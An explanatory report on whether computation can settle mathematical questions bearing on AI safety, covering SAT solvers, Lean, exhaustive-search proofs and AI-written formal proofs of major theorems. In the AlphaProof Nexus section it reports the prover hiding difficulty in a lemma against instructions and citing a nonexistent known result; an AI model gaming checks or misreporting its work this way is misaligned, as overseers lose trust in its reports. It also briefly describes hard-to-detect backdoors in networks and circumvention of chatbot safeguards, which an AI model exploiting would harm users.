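# Does More Computation Resolve the Mathematical Uncertainties That Matter for AI Safety?

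## What does it mean for computation to settle a question?

A computation settles a mathematical question when a machine, following fixed rules, reaches an answer that other people can check. The machine may try every case, find a proof, or check a proof that came from elsewhere. In November 2026, a proof written with an AI system resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and computer programs confirmed the proof within about a day.

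AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from acting in harmful or dangerous ways. Some of its open questions look mathematical, and some researchers hope to settle them with computation. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that powerful hardware should run only software that carries a proof that it meets agreed requirements, with AI finding the proofs. How far this approach could go depends on what kinds of questions are open, and sorting them requires some terms.

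### Statements, proofs and checks

A statement is a claim that is either true or false, and a proof is a chain of steps that derives it from agreed starting points. Mathematicians can write a statement down exactly many years before anyone can prove it. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported a formal statement of the hypothesis, written in a language exact enough for a program to process, although no proof existed at the time.

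On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) noted that there was no paper to referee, only source code for a machine to check. Checkers had to examine the formal statement as well as the proof, because a valid proof of a slightly different statement would have left the hypothesis open. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), they confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement, and that the proof is valid.

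Finding a proof can also take far more work than checking one. Someone may need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes a single multiplication. For the Riemann hypothesis, finding a proof took 167 years and checking it took about a day. Tegmark and Omohundro rest much of their case on this gap. If a proof can be checked reliably and with little computation, nobody has to trust whoever found it, even if the finder is an AI system with bad intentions.

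Whether computation can settle a question also depends on how many cases the question covers. Whether 8,051 is prime is a finite question, because only finitely many numbers could divide it. The Riemann hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros, which can't all be checked one at a time. A long run of successes is not safe evidence either. For example, li(*x*) is a standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x*. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, which cites papers by Jan Büthe and by Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen, the estimate never falls below the true count for *x* up to 10¹⁹. Yet there is a proof that the true count overtakes the estimate near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

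A single counterexample refutes a claim about infinitely many cases, so a search might refute such a claim by finding one. Confirming the claim takes a proof. A proof is finite, even at 17 million lines, so a computer can check it.

### The tools

Many finite questions can be expressed as a SAT (short for "satisfiability") problem, which means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a given logical formula true. The formula "*a* and not *b*" is true when *a* is true and *b* is false, but no assignment makes "*a* and not *a*" true. A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so one with 300 variables has more assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe. A SAT solver is a program that finds an assignment that works or shows that none exists, usually without trying every assignment.

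When the answer is yes, the assignment itself is the evidence. A no answer has no such assignment to show, so the solver has to produce a certificate, which is a record of its reasoning that a simpler, separate program can check. For example, a certificate for the formula "(*a* or *b*) and (*a* or not *b*) and (not *a*)" needs two lines: the first two parts together force *a* to be true, whatever *b* is, and this contradicts the third part. A checker can confirm both lines without knowing how the solver found them and without trying any of the four assignments.

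Most mathematics does not fit into a formula of this kind. It can instead be written in a proof assistant, a program in which people (and now AI systems) write formal statements and proofs, which the program then checks. For example, a user can enter a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and the software will either accept it or show which step does not follow. The main proof assistant in this report is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013.

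A proof assistant is a large piece of software that could contain many bugs, so its designers put the final check into a small part, the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes Lean's kernel as a trusted component that every proof has to pass. For example, if an elaborate search routine in Lean finds a proof that 17 + 18 = 35, the proof counts only once the kernel has checked it. Breitner, who writes proof checkers, also recommends running several independent ones, because a bug in one will hopefully be absent from the others.

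A proof library, such as Lean's Mathlib, is a shared store of formal definitions and theorems that later proofs can reuse. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* gives an example of how such a library grows. At a two-week workshop in June 2025, participants finished a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Mathematicians had known the theorem for over a century, but in formalizing it the participants produced a new stock of coded intermediate results that anyone can now build on.

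All this machinery tests only correctness. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, one of the workshop's leaders, remarks in the same article that Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35, which is correct but of no interest to anyone. Someone still has to choose what to prove. For a computer system, that means choosing a specification, a precise statement of the property the system is supposed to have. One example from Tegmark and Omohundro is that it is impossible to gain access to the computer without valid credentials. They consider this quite easy to write down formally. Meeting it is harder, and they point out that embarrassing security flaws keep turning up even in basic components such as Secure Shell, a standard program for logging in to remote machines.

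Formal verification means proving that a mathematical description of a system satisfies its specification. A well-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers built together with formal proofs of its properties. Tegmark and Omohundro say this took "gargantuan effort". Such a proof applies to the physical machine only to the extent that the mathematical description matches it.

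### Logical uncertainty

People can be unsure of something even when they already have all the information needed to settle it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an observer who knows a computer's program but not its output. The output might depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, or on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, which the observer has never calculated. Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, and someone has to look at the coin to resolve it because thinking cannot reveal how it landed. Uncertainty about the digit is logical, and thinking or computing reduces it.

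That digit is easy to compute. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports a calculation of pi to 314 trillion digits, which took a single server nearly 110 days. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan considers the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, which is far beyond any such record. Yuan observes that most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth. Yet the digit isn't random, because the definition of pi already fixes its value.

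*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents smaller than the world they reason about, defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. An agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the world but be able to work out only very roughly what follows.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. Under its rules, if *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because in logic anything implies a true mathematical statement. So a perfectly rational reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to Good's work in 1950. They also collect the requirements people have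 since proposed for a reasoner with limited time. Such a reasoner should give a probability of about 10% to a far-off digit being a 7, give two claims it knows to be incompatible a total of no more than 100% even if it cannot yet prove either, and avoid complete certainty where it has no proof.

Enough computation will settle any digit of pi, but it may not settle a claim about infinitely many cases, since for some such claims no computation is sure to reach an answer. *Logical Uncertainty*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for AI safety research, therefore overgeneralizes when it says that only a finite amount of computing power separates logical uncertainty from certainty.

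Real problems usually involve both logical and empirical uncertainty, and AI systems are an example. Most current ones are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the program does well on examples. The developer has all the weights, and the response to a given input follows from them by arithmetic, apart from any randomness added on purpose. Even so, the developer may have no idea whether some input would produce instructions for a weapon. That uncertainty is logical because the weights already determine the answer, while uncertainty about whether a customer will type that input is empirical.

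### Five kinds of uncertainty in AI safety

The uncertainties that matter for AI safety can be sorted into five kinds, according to what one would have to find out.

Some questions are about finite facts that a search could settle. One example is whether a multiplication circuit in a chip that runs AI systems ever returns a wrong product. There are 65,536 possible pairs of inputs for 8-bit numbers and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 32-bit numbers. Engineers can turn the question into a SAT problem by writing a formula that is true exactly when the circuit's output differs from the correct product. An assignment that makes the formula true gives inputs that expose a bug, and a proof that no such assignment exists shows that the circuit always multiplies correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro note that checking chip designs with solvers was already routine by 2000.

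Other questions, such as how well a neural network will handle inputs that were not among its training examples, call for a general theorem. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point to efforts to build a rigorous theory of this kind of generalization. They suggest that such a theory could let a developer test a system on a narrow range of inputs and draw principled conclusions about a wider one. A theorem of this kind would hold for a whole class of networks, including ones that nobody has trained yet.

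A developer about to release a product also wants to know about one particular trained network. Someone may have planted a backdoor in it, so that it behaves well until a secret trigger appears in the input. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that a backdoor can be cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who lacks the trigger. Weaknesses that nobody planted can stay hidden too. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated in detail over several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its public release, exploiting weaknesses that had been in the weights throughout testing.

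Which property we want is a different kind of question. We may want a chatbot never to give harmful advice, but "harmful" is not yet a mathematical term. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts, so a robust definition would need a very detailed account of the world. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then somebody has to define belief for a neural network. There are theoretical proposals for formally defining harm and causation, but choosing among them means deciding what people care about, which is a different task from calculating.

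Finally, a mathematical model may not fit the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. This suggests that the car will probably fail less than once in a million miles under the same conditions, but the estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Better physics would not always solve this problem. Whether a molecule is toxic to people, another of their examples, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone.

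The circuit and the theory of learning look like mathematics from the start. The trained network does too, because it is a list of numbers with rules for combining them, but a question about it may not be mathematical. For example, "Does this network have a backdoor?" becomes a mathematical question only when someone has said which behaviour would count as bad. The other two, the property we want and the fit between model and world, have to be turned into mathematics first.

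Dalrymple and colleagues name the components this requires. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A verifier then supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the self-driving car, engineers would have to write down what counts as a collision and how other drivers might behave before anyone could look for a proof that the car avoids collisions. The proof would cover only the drivers in the model. Whether real drivers stay within the range of behaviour the engineers allowed for is an empirical question.

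## What has exhaustive search settled?

### The four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. There are infinitely many maps, so no program can try them all. Appel and Haken instead considered the smallest map that would need a fifth colour and showed that it cannot exist.

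If this smallest map had a country with only three neighbours, shrinking that country to a point would leave a map with one country fewer, which four colours are enough for. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, so the country could take a remaining colour when put back, and the map wouldn't need a fifth. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries "reducible" if any colouring of the rest of the map extends to it, sometimes after swapping colours. As *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* explains, the smallest counterexample can't contain a reducible arrangement.

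Appel and Haken therefore needed a list of reducible arrangements that no candidate map could avoid, and their list had 1,834 entries. According to the encyclopedia article *Four color theorem*, a computer took over a thousand hours to check that each was reducible. The argument that no map avoids the whole list filled more than 400 pages, which people checked by hand.

Some mathematicians had hoped for a short proof that would show why four colours are enough. Others distrusted the program, since programs often contain errors and no referee could repeat its work by hand. Proofs by hand can also be wrong. In 1890, P. J. Heawood pointed out that Alfred Kempe's earlier supposed proof of the same theorem relied, for a country with five neighbours, on two colour swaps that do not always work together. To answer the doubts about computer proofs, Georges Gonthier rewrote all of a later proof by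 Robertson and colleagues, including its calculations, in the proof assistant Coq in 2005. Gonthier explains in *The Four Colour Theorem* that a reader has to review only the statement of the theorem, because Coq checks the other 99.8%.

Referees had more trouble with the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal balls is denser than the way shops stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. They reduced the question about infinitely many balls to one about the balls close to a single central ball, whose possible arrangements fall into finitely many types. Computers listed the types and did the calculations that ruled out any denser packing. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the proof as a long mathematical text with three major pieces of computer code.

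The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. In 2003 they reported that they were "99% certain" it was sound but could not verify all the computer calculations, according to experimentalmath.info's *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* (2014). Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that the referees became exhausted and quit, and that the proof was not published in full until nearly eight years after submission. The journal also adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs, warning that "the computer part may not be checked line-by-line".

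Hales responded in January 2003 by announcing Flyspeck, a project to turn both the text and the code into a formal proof that would not depend on referees. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes the finished work, which took a large team more than a decade and uses two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. They can check the main argument, which assumes that three large calculations are correct, in about five hours on one ordinary processor. The project also formally proved the calculations, which the referees had been unable to check.

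### How a SAT solver searches

For both of these proofs, people decided how to divide the problem into cases and wrote programs specifically for that problem. A SAT solver is a general-purpose program that divides problems into cases automatically. A small example shows how.

Early in the twentieth century, Issai Schur studied the problem of colouring the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a fixed number of colours while avoiding any sum *a* + *b* = *c* whose numbers all have the same colour. The numbers *a* and *b* may be equal, so 1 + 1 = 2 counts. How far can one get with red and blue?

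*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2018) uses this puzzle as an introductory example. We can write the question of whether the numbers 1 to 5 have such a colouring as a formula by giving each number a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. The formula has to cover six sums: 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4, 2 + 2 = 4, 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5. Each sum produces two clauses, which are conditions joined by "or". For 2 + 3 = 5 they are "2 is red or 3 is red or 5 is red" and "2 is blue or 3 is blue or 5 is blue". A valid colouring has to satisfy all twelve clauses.

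The solver starts by guessing that 1 is red, rather than going through all 32 colourings. Because 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 must be blue, and because 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 must be red. Now 1 and 4 are both red, so 3 must be blue (1 + 3 = 4) and 5 must be blue (1 + 4 = 5). But then 2, 3 and 5 are all blue, which is not allowed because 2 + 3 = 5. The guess forced every other colour, because each time all but one of the options in some clause had already failed.

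The solver now adds the clause "1 is blue" to the formula. The same steps with the colours exchanged then lead to the same failure, so no colouring of 1 to 5 works. A colouring of 1 to 4 does work (1 and 4 red, 2 and 3 blue), so the limit for two colours is 4.

The certificate for this result has two lines, "1 is blue" and a contradiction. To check the first line, a separate program assumes the opposite, works out the forced colours and reaches the clash between 2, 3 and 5. It then accepts "1 is blue" as a fact, works out the forced colours again and finds the second clash.

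Adding clauses after a failure is called learning, and it saves far more work on larger problems. In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann look at a version of the puzzle in which *a* and *b* must differ. Two colours are then enough for the numbers 1 to 8, and the task is to show that they are not enough for 1 to 9. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 and 4 must be red, so 6 must be blue, so 7 and 9 must be red, which makes 2 + 7 = 9 a sum in one colour. The solver learns the clause "1 is red or 3 is red", which excludes 128 of the 512 colourings. Six cases of this kind rule out all 512.

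On hard problems, a few guesses don't lead to a contradiction, and the solver can search for a long time without making progress. Cube-and-conquer, a method from 2012, first splits the problem into many smaller ones. One program tests which variables would simplify the formula most, whichever value they took, and branches on those. Each branch ends in a "cube", a list of assumptions. For the puzzle above, the cubes might be "1 is blue", "1 is red and 3 is blue", and "1 is red and 3 is red". A second program then solves each cube separately, by guessing and learning, and thousands of processors can share the work. A further check has to confirm that the cubes together cover every possibility.

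Splitting a problem can save time even without extra processors. When Heule tried different numbers of cubes on one part of the five-colour Schur problem, a single processor core finished fastest with about 10,000 cubes.

### The largest searches

The best-known result of cube-and-conquer concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the whole numbers can be split into two parts so that neither contains a triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that they can't. A suitable split exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Trying every split of 7,825 numbers would mean checking 2⁷⁸²⁵ possibilities. The team expected to need about 300,000 hours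 of processor time with the standard settings for choosing where to branch, and reduced this to 35,000 by adjusting the settings by hand.

Schur's problem with five colours took more computing. The limits for one to four colours are 1, 4, 13 and 44. Mathematicians had known since 1994 of a five-colouring that reaches 160, and Heule proved that none reaches 161. Checking the certificate took a little more than 36 years of processor time, over twice as long as the search.

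Exhaustive search has also settled how many points, with no three on a line, guarantee that some six of them form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Mathematicians knew an arrangement of 29 points without such a hexagon, and Heule and Scheucher proved in *Happy Ending* that 30 points always contain one. Points can lie in infinitely many positions, but all that matters here is whether, in each group of three taken from left to right, the third point lies above or below the line through the first two. Thirty points have 4,060 such groups, so 4,060 true-or-false variables can describe any arrangement.

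Keller's conjecture, from 1930, says that whenever equal cubes fill a space of any dimension without gaps, two of them share an entire face. Mathematicians had proved it up to dimension six and refuted it from dimension eight upward, leaving only dimension seven. Decades of work by hand had shown that this case could be settled by checking any one of three finite networks for a set of 128 points that are all directly connected to one another. Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019), in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*, found that none of the three contains such a set, so the conjecture holds in dimension seven.

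The table gives the size of each search. A CPU year is the work that one processor core does in a year.

| Problem | Subproblems | Solving time | Certificate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, two parts, up to 7,825 | 1,000,000 | about 4 CPU years | almost 200 terabytes | Heule and colleagues |
| Schur's sums, five colours, up to 161 | 10,330,615 | over 14 CPU years | over 2 petabytes | Heule |
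| Empty hexagon in 30 points | 312,418 | just under 2 CPU years | 180 terabytes | Heule and Scheucher |
| Keller's conjecture, dimension seven (largest network) | 38,616 | 82 CPU hours | 224 gigabytes | Brakensiek and colleagues |

The certificates use different file formats, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. Because the work splits well across processors, the Pythagorean triples search took only about two days on 800 cores, and Schur's problem took under three days. Few people could download a 200-terabyte certificate, so Heule, Kullmann and Marek published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate it. Heule and Scheucher didn't store their certificate. Instead, a checker read each part while the solver was producing it.

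SAT solvers have continued to settle open questions. *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) used one to resolve a central problem in fair division, which is whether people can always divide a set of indivisible items so that anyone's envy of another person's share would disappear no matter which single item was removed from that share. For three people and seven items, the solver took about 30 hours to show that they can. For three people and eight items, it took about 20 hours and found a counterexample, which surprised the team.

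Other recent problems needed much less computing. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) studies which patterns of wins and losses between candidates can arise from the majority votes of five people. Solving one formula took just under 20 minutes on a single core. *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (2026) concerns placing points in a cubic grid with no three on a line. A solver took minutes to decide one case that would have taken a plain search an estimated 88 days on one core. Finite searches can also contribute to results about infinitely many cases. Norin's conjecture concerns coloured cubes in any number of dimensions, and *From the Finite to the Infinite* (2025) used SAT to sharpen what mathematicians know about it as the dimension grows.

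### What the solved questions have in common

All of these questions can be stated briefly and exactly. The program that wrote out the Pythagorean formula is 19 lines long, and a dozen lines are enough for Schur's. This matters because a solver tests only the formula it receives. If the formula is stricter than the original question, it may have no solution even though the question has one. *EFX Allocations for Three Agents and Seven or Eight Chores* (2026) discusses this danger for its own formulas and compares its clauses with a separate program written directly from the definition. Akrami and colleagues went further and proved in Lean that their formula matched the question about fair division. In *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp later used Coq to verify the steps that had relied on informal argument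 or unverified programs, including the 19-line one.

People also had to reduce each question to finitely many cases. For the Pythagorean triples, they only had to observe that if the numbers up to 7,825 can't be split, no larger set can be either. For Keller's conjecture, the reduction took most of a century. Even a finite question can be too large to search. When Heule and Kullmann allowed three parts instead of two, they found that the numbers up to 10 million can be split without a triple in any part. The limit, if there is one, is higher, and they think nobody may ever find it. Nobody can tell in advance whether a solver will solve a given formula in a reasonable time, since no known method is fast on all formulas.

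Exploiting symmetry made several of the searches feasible. Exchanging the colours in a valid colouring leaves it valid, so with five colours a solver might do the same work 120 times over. To avoid this, Heule added clauses that fix the order of the colours. Brakensiek and colleagues estimated that their smallest network would take a few CPU years with general-purpose methods for removing symmetry, but it took 43 hours with methods designed for the problem. They argued by hand that they could fix some coordinates of three of the 128 points, and this was the only part of their treatment of symmetry that no program had checked. But more symmetry does not always help a solver. Heule and Kullmann report that Ramsey numbers, the sizes a network must reach before certain patterns have to appear in it, have too much structure for current solvers.

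The last shared feature is that someone else can check the answer. This was not true of an earlier search for the sixth van der Waerden number, which is the smallest n such that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to n with two colours gives six evenly spaced numbers the same colour. The search ran for months on several computer clusters and some special-purpose chips. It gave the answer 1,132 but produced no certificate. Heule and Kullmann point out that nobody can therefore verify that the search covered every case or that the chips worked correctly.

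### Do these proofs explain anything?

Many mathematicians object that a proof by exhaustive search gives no understanding. Cook remarks in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that everyone accepts the four colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved, but that there is still no proof a person could read to see why it is true. The newer certificates are even harder to understand. Heule, Kullmann and Marek themselves describe such a proof as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. A proof that people don't understand is also hard to extend. The proof for two parts, for example, gives no hint of what happens with three.

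Heule and Kullmann reply that a short proof may not exist. They call a short statement "alien" if every proof of it is enormous, and they suspect that the exact limit of 7,825 is an example. They argue that ignoring such statements would leave random holes in mathematics, and they consider why some short statements have only long proofs to be one of the most important questions of our time. Their point is fair, but nobody has shown that the Pythagorean result lacks a short proof, and one was found in a related case. After a SAT solver settled the first open case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns patterns that no endless sequence of +1s and −1s can avoid, a mathematician proved the general statement by conventional methods.

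They also argue that studying huge proofs can help people understand a problem. The evidence for this is better than the objection suggests. Akrami and colleagues searched for a more symmetrical version of the solver's counterexample and ended up with one that a reader can verify by hand. Heule and Scheucher noticed that their solver kept discarding certain conditions as unnecessary. When they worked out why, they found that one empty triangle inside a hexagon is enough to guarantee an empty hexagon somewhere. This insight and others cut the estimated computing time from 1,000 CPU years to about two.

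The solver's output partly explains the Pythagorean result. In every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part, while 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't go into either part. No one has explained why those four numbers always end up where they do.

Heule and Kullmann's strongest practical argument is that questions about safety and security call for knowledge more than understanding, as long as people can trust the answer. Looking for a bug in a chip is much like looking for a split without Pythagorean triples, and engineers can act on a verified "no bug" without understanding the proof. But that answer covers only the circuit in the formula, so engineers have to run the check again if they change the design.

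## What have proof libraries and AI provers settled?

### How a proof library grows

A certificate from a SAT solver settles one formula and rarely helps with the next. But anyone who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from Mathlib, Lean's proof library, instead of proving it again. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib in 2017. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the library now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors.

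Mathlib's definitions are as useful as its theorems. Because it defines the zeta function, anyone can state the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines without first building the function from more basic notions.

People used to write formal proofs by hand, and Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. AI systems can now do much of this work through autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs. In January 2026 Josef Urban described 130,000 lines of formal topology produced in two weeks. In March Math Inc. announced a formal proof of which sphere packing is best in 24 dimensions. The proof was about 500,000 lines long, later pruned to about 200,000. By May a group at Meta had autoformalized much of 26 textbooks.

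### How an AI prover works

Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write proofs in ordinary English, but experts then have to check them for subtle mistakes. An AI prover combines a language model with a proof assistant, software that rejects every invalid step. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus.

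The system starts from a file that states the theorem, followed by "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The model can therefore write a plan as a series of lemmas (intermediate theorems), leave them unproved, and use Lean to confirm that together they would prove the theorem. It then tries to prove each lemma. Lean checks every change, and the model uses the error messages to try again. If a session ends with gaps left, the model adds notes on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there. The proof is complete when no "sorry" remains.

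One question the team tried comes from Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed over a thousand problems. It concerns two sets of whole numbers. *A* contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, ...), and *B* contains the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, ...). Erdős asked whether the share of numbers up to *N* that are the sum of a number from *A* and a number from *B* always stays above some fixed positive level, or comes arbitrarily close to zero for some large *N*.

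The model guessed that it comes arbitrarily close to zero, and wrote four lemmas. AlphaProof, a specialized program for proving short formal statements, quickly proved three but failed on the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty. The model then split the fourth lemma into two parts to be proved in order. The first was that some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4, and the second was that the sums leave a gap near those places.

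A gap appears when a power of 3 and a power of 4 are fairly close, as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are. The largest member of *A* below 243 is 121 and the largest member of *B* below 256 is 85, which add up to 206, so no number from 207 to 242 is the sum of a member of *A* and a member of *B*. With the lemma split in this way, AlphaProof proved every part, which settled a question open since 1996.

AlphaProof Nexus runs many AI agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task in many steps using tools such as Lean. In the full version, the agents share a pool of unfinished proofs, and a cheaper model ranks these by how promising they look. In the basic version, each agent works alone and without AlphaProof. The basic version solved all nine of the Erdős questions that the full version solved, although the harder ones cost more. The team compared the two versions only on those nine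 questions, so the results don't show how they would compare on others.

When the system failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when its instructions forbade this. In other cases it left a lemma unproved because it was supposedly a known result, but the team found that no such result existed. A reader of an English proof might have missed either problem, but in Lean a "sorry" still marked the missing proof.

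### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize a proof, with £1 million of funding over five years. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete formal proof in 11 days.

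The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents worked on it and produced about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional mathematical directions, such as asking for a particular theorem to be finished soon.

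The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Peng then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had developed with collaborators. There, the agents in effect built their own proof library as they worked. The platform maps which theorems depend on which others, so agents can see what to prove next, and stores a plain-language description of each theorem, so they can find and reuse one another's work.

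In *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the formalization, since he was already 99.9% sure the proof was correct. But he was impressed that AI could formalize thousands of pages of existing literature in 11 days.

### Navier–Stokes and the October release

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for determining whether, according to these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it.

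On September 1, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups of agents tried to prove that a fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction) in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others.

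A group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof about 88 hours after the start, and putting it into Lean took another 17 hours. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion across all the problems. The Navier–Stokes total was more than 20 times the number of tokens Claude used for Fermat's Last Theorem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) put the computing cost at millions of dollars.

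The agents built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the approach of using an outside force, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been using a similar method with Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI adopted it after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says that a rumour about other people's results prompted its effort, but denies having used their prompts or proofs. People also disagree about what the proof settles. The official problem allows an outside force, but many experts had pictured it without one, and Scientific American reported that some might see the solution as a loophole.

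On October 6, OpenAI released 722 more papers from its internal model, organized into 372 groups of results. These took much less computing. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average computing used was equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

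### The Riemann hypothesis, in August and in November

Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line, which is the line in the Riemann hypothesis. That month, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to settle the hypothesis.

Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 agents for a day and a half. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they raised the share of zeros proven to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The argument combined several recent papers with one from 2000 in a way that nobody had tried. The two sessions used 31 million tokens, and Sumner mostly contributed encouragement such as "keep going". Anthropic wrote that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof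 of the hypothesis.

About three months later, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since student days and played a much larger part than Sumner had. Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and guiding Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. From there Claude found many of the decisive steps, some in areas Alpöge had not mastered. The timeline in this account starts on October 6. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts.

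A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the 17 million lines of Lean. Much of that length was unnecessary. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines.

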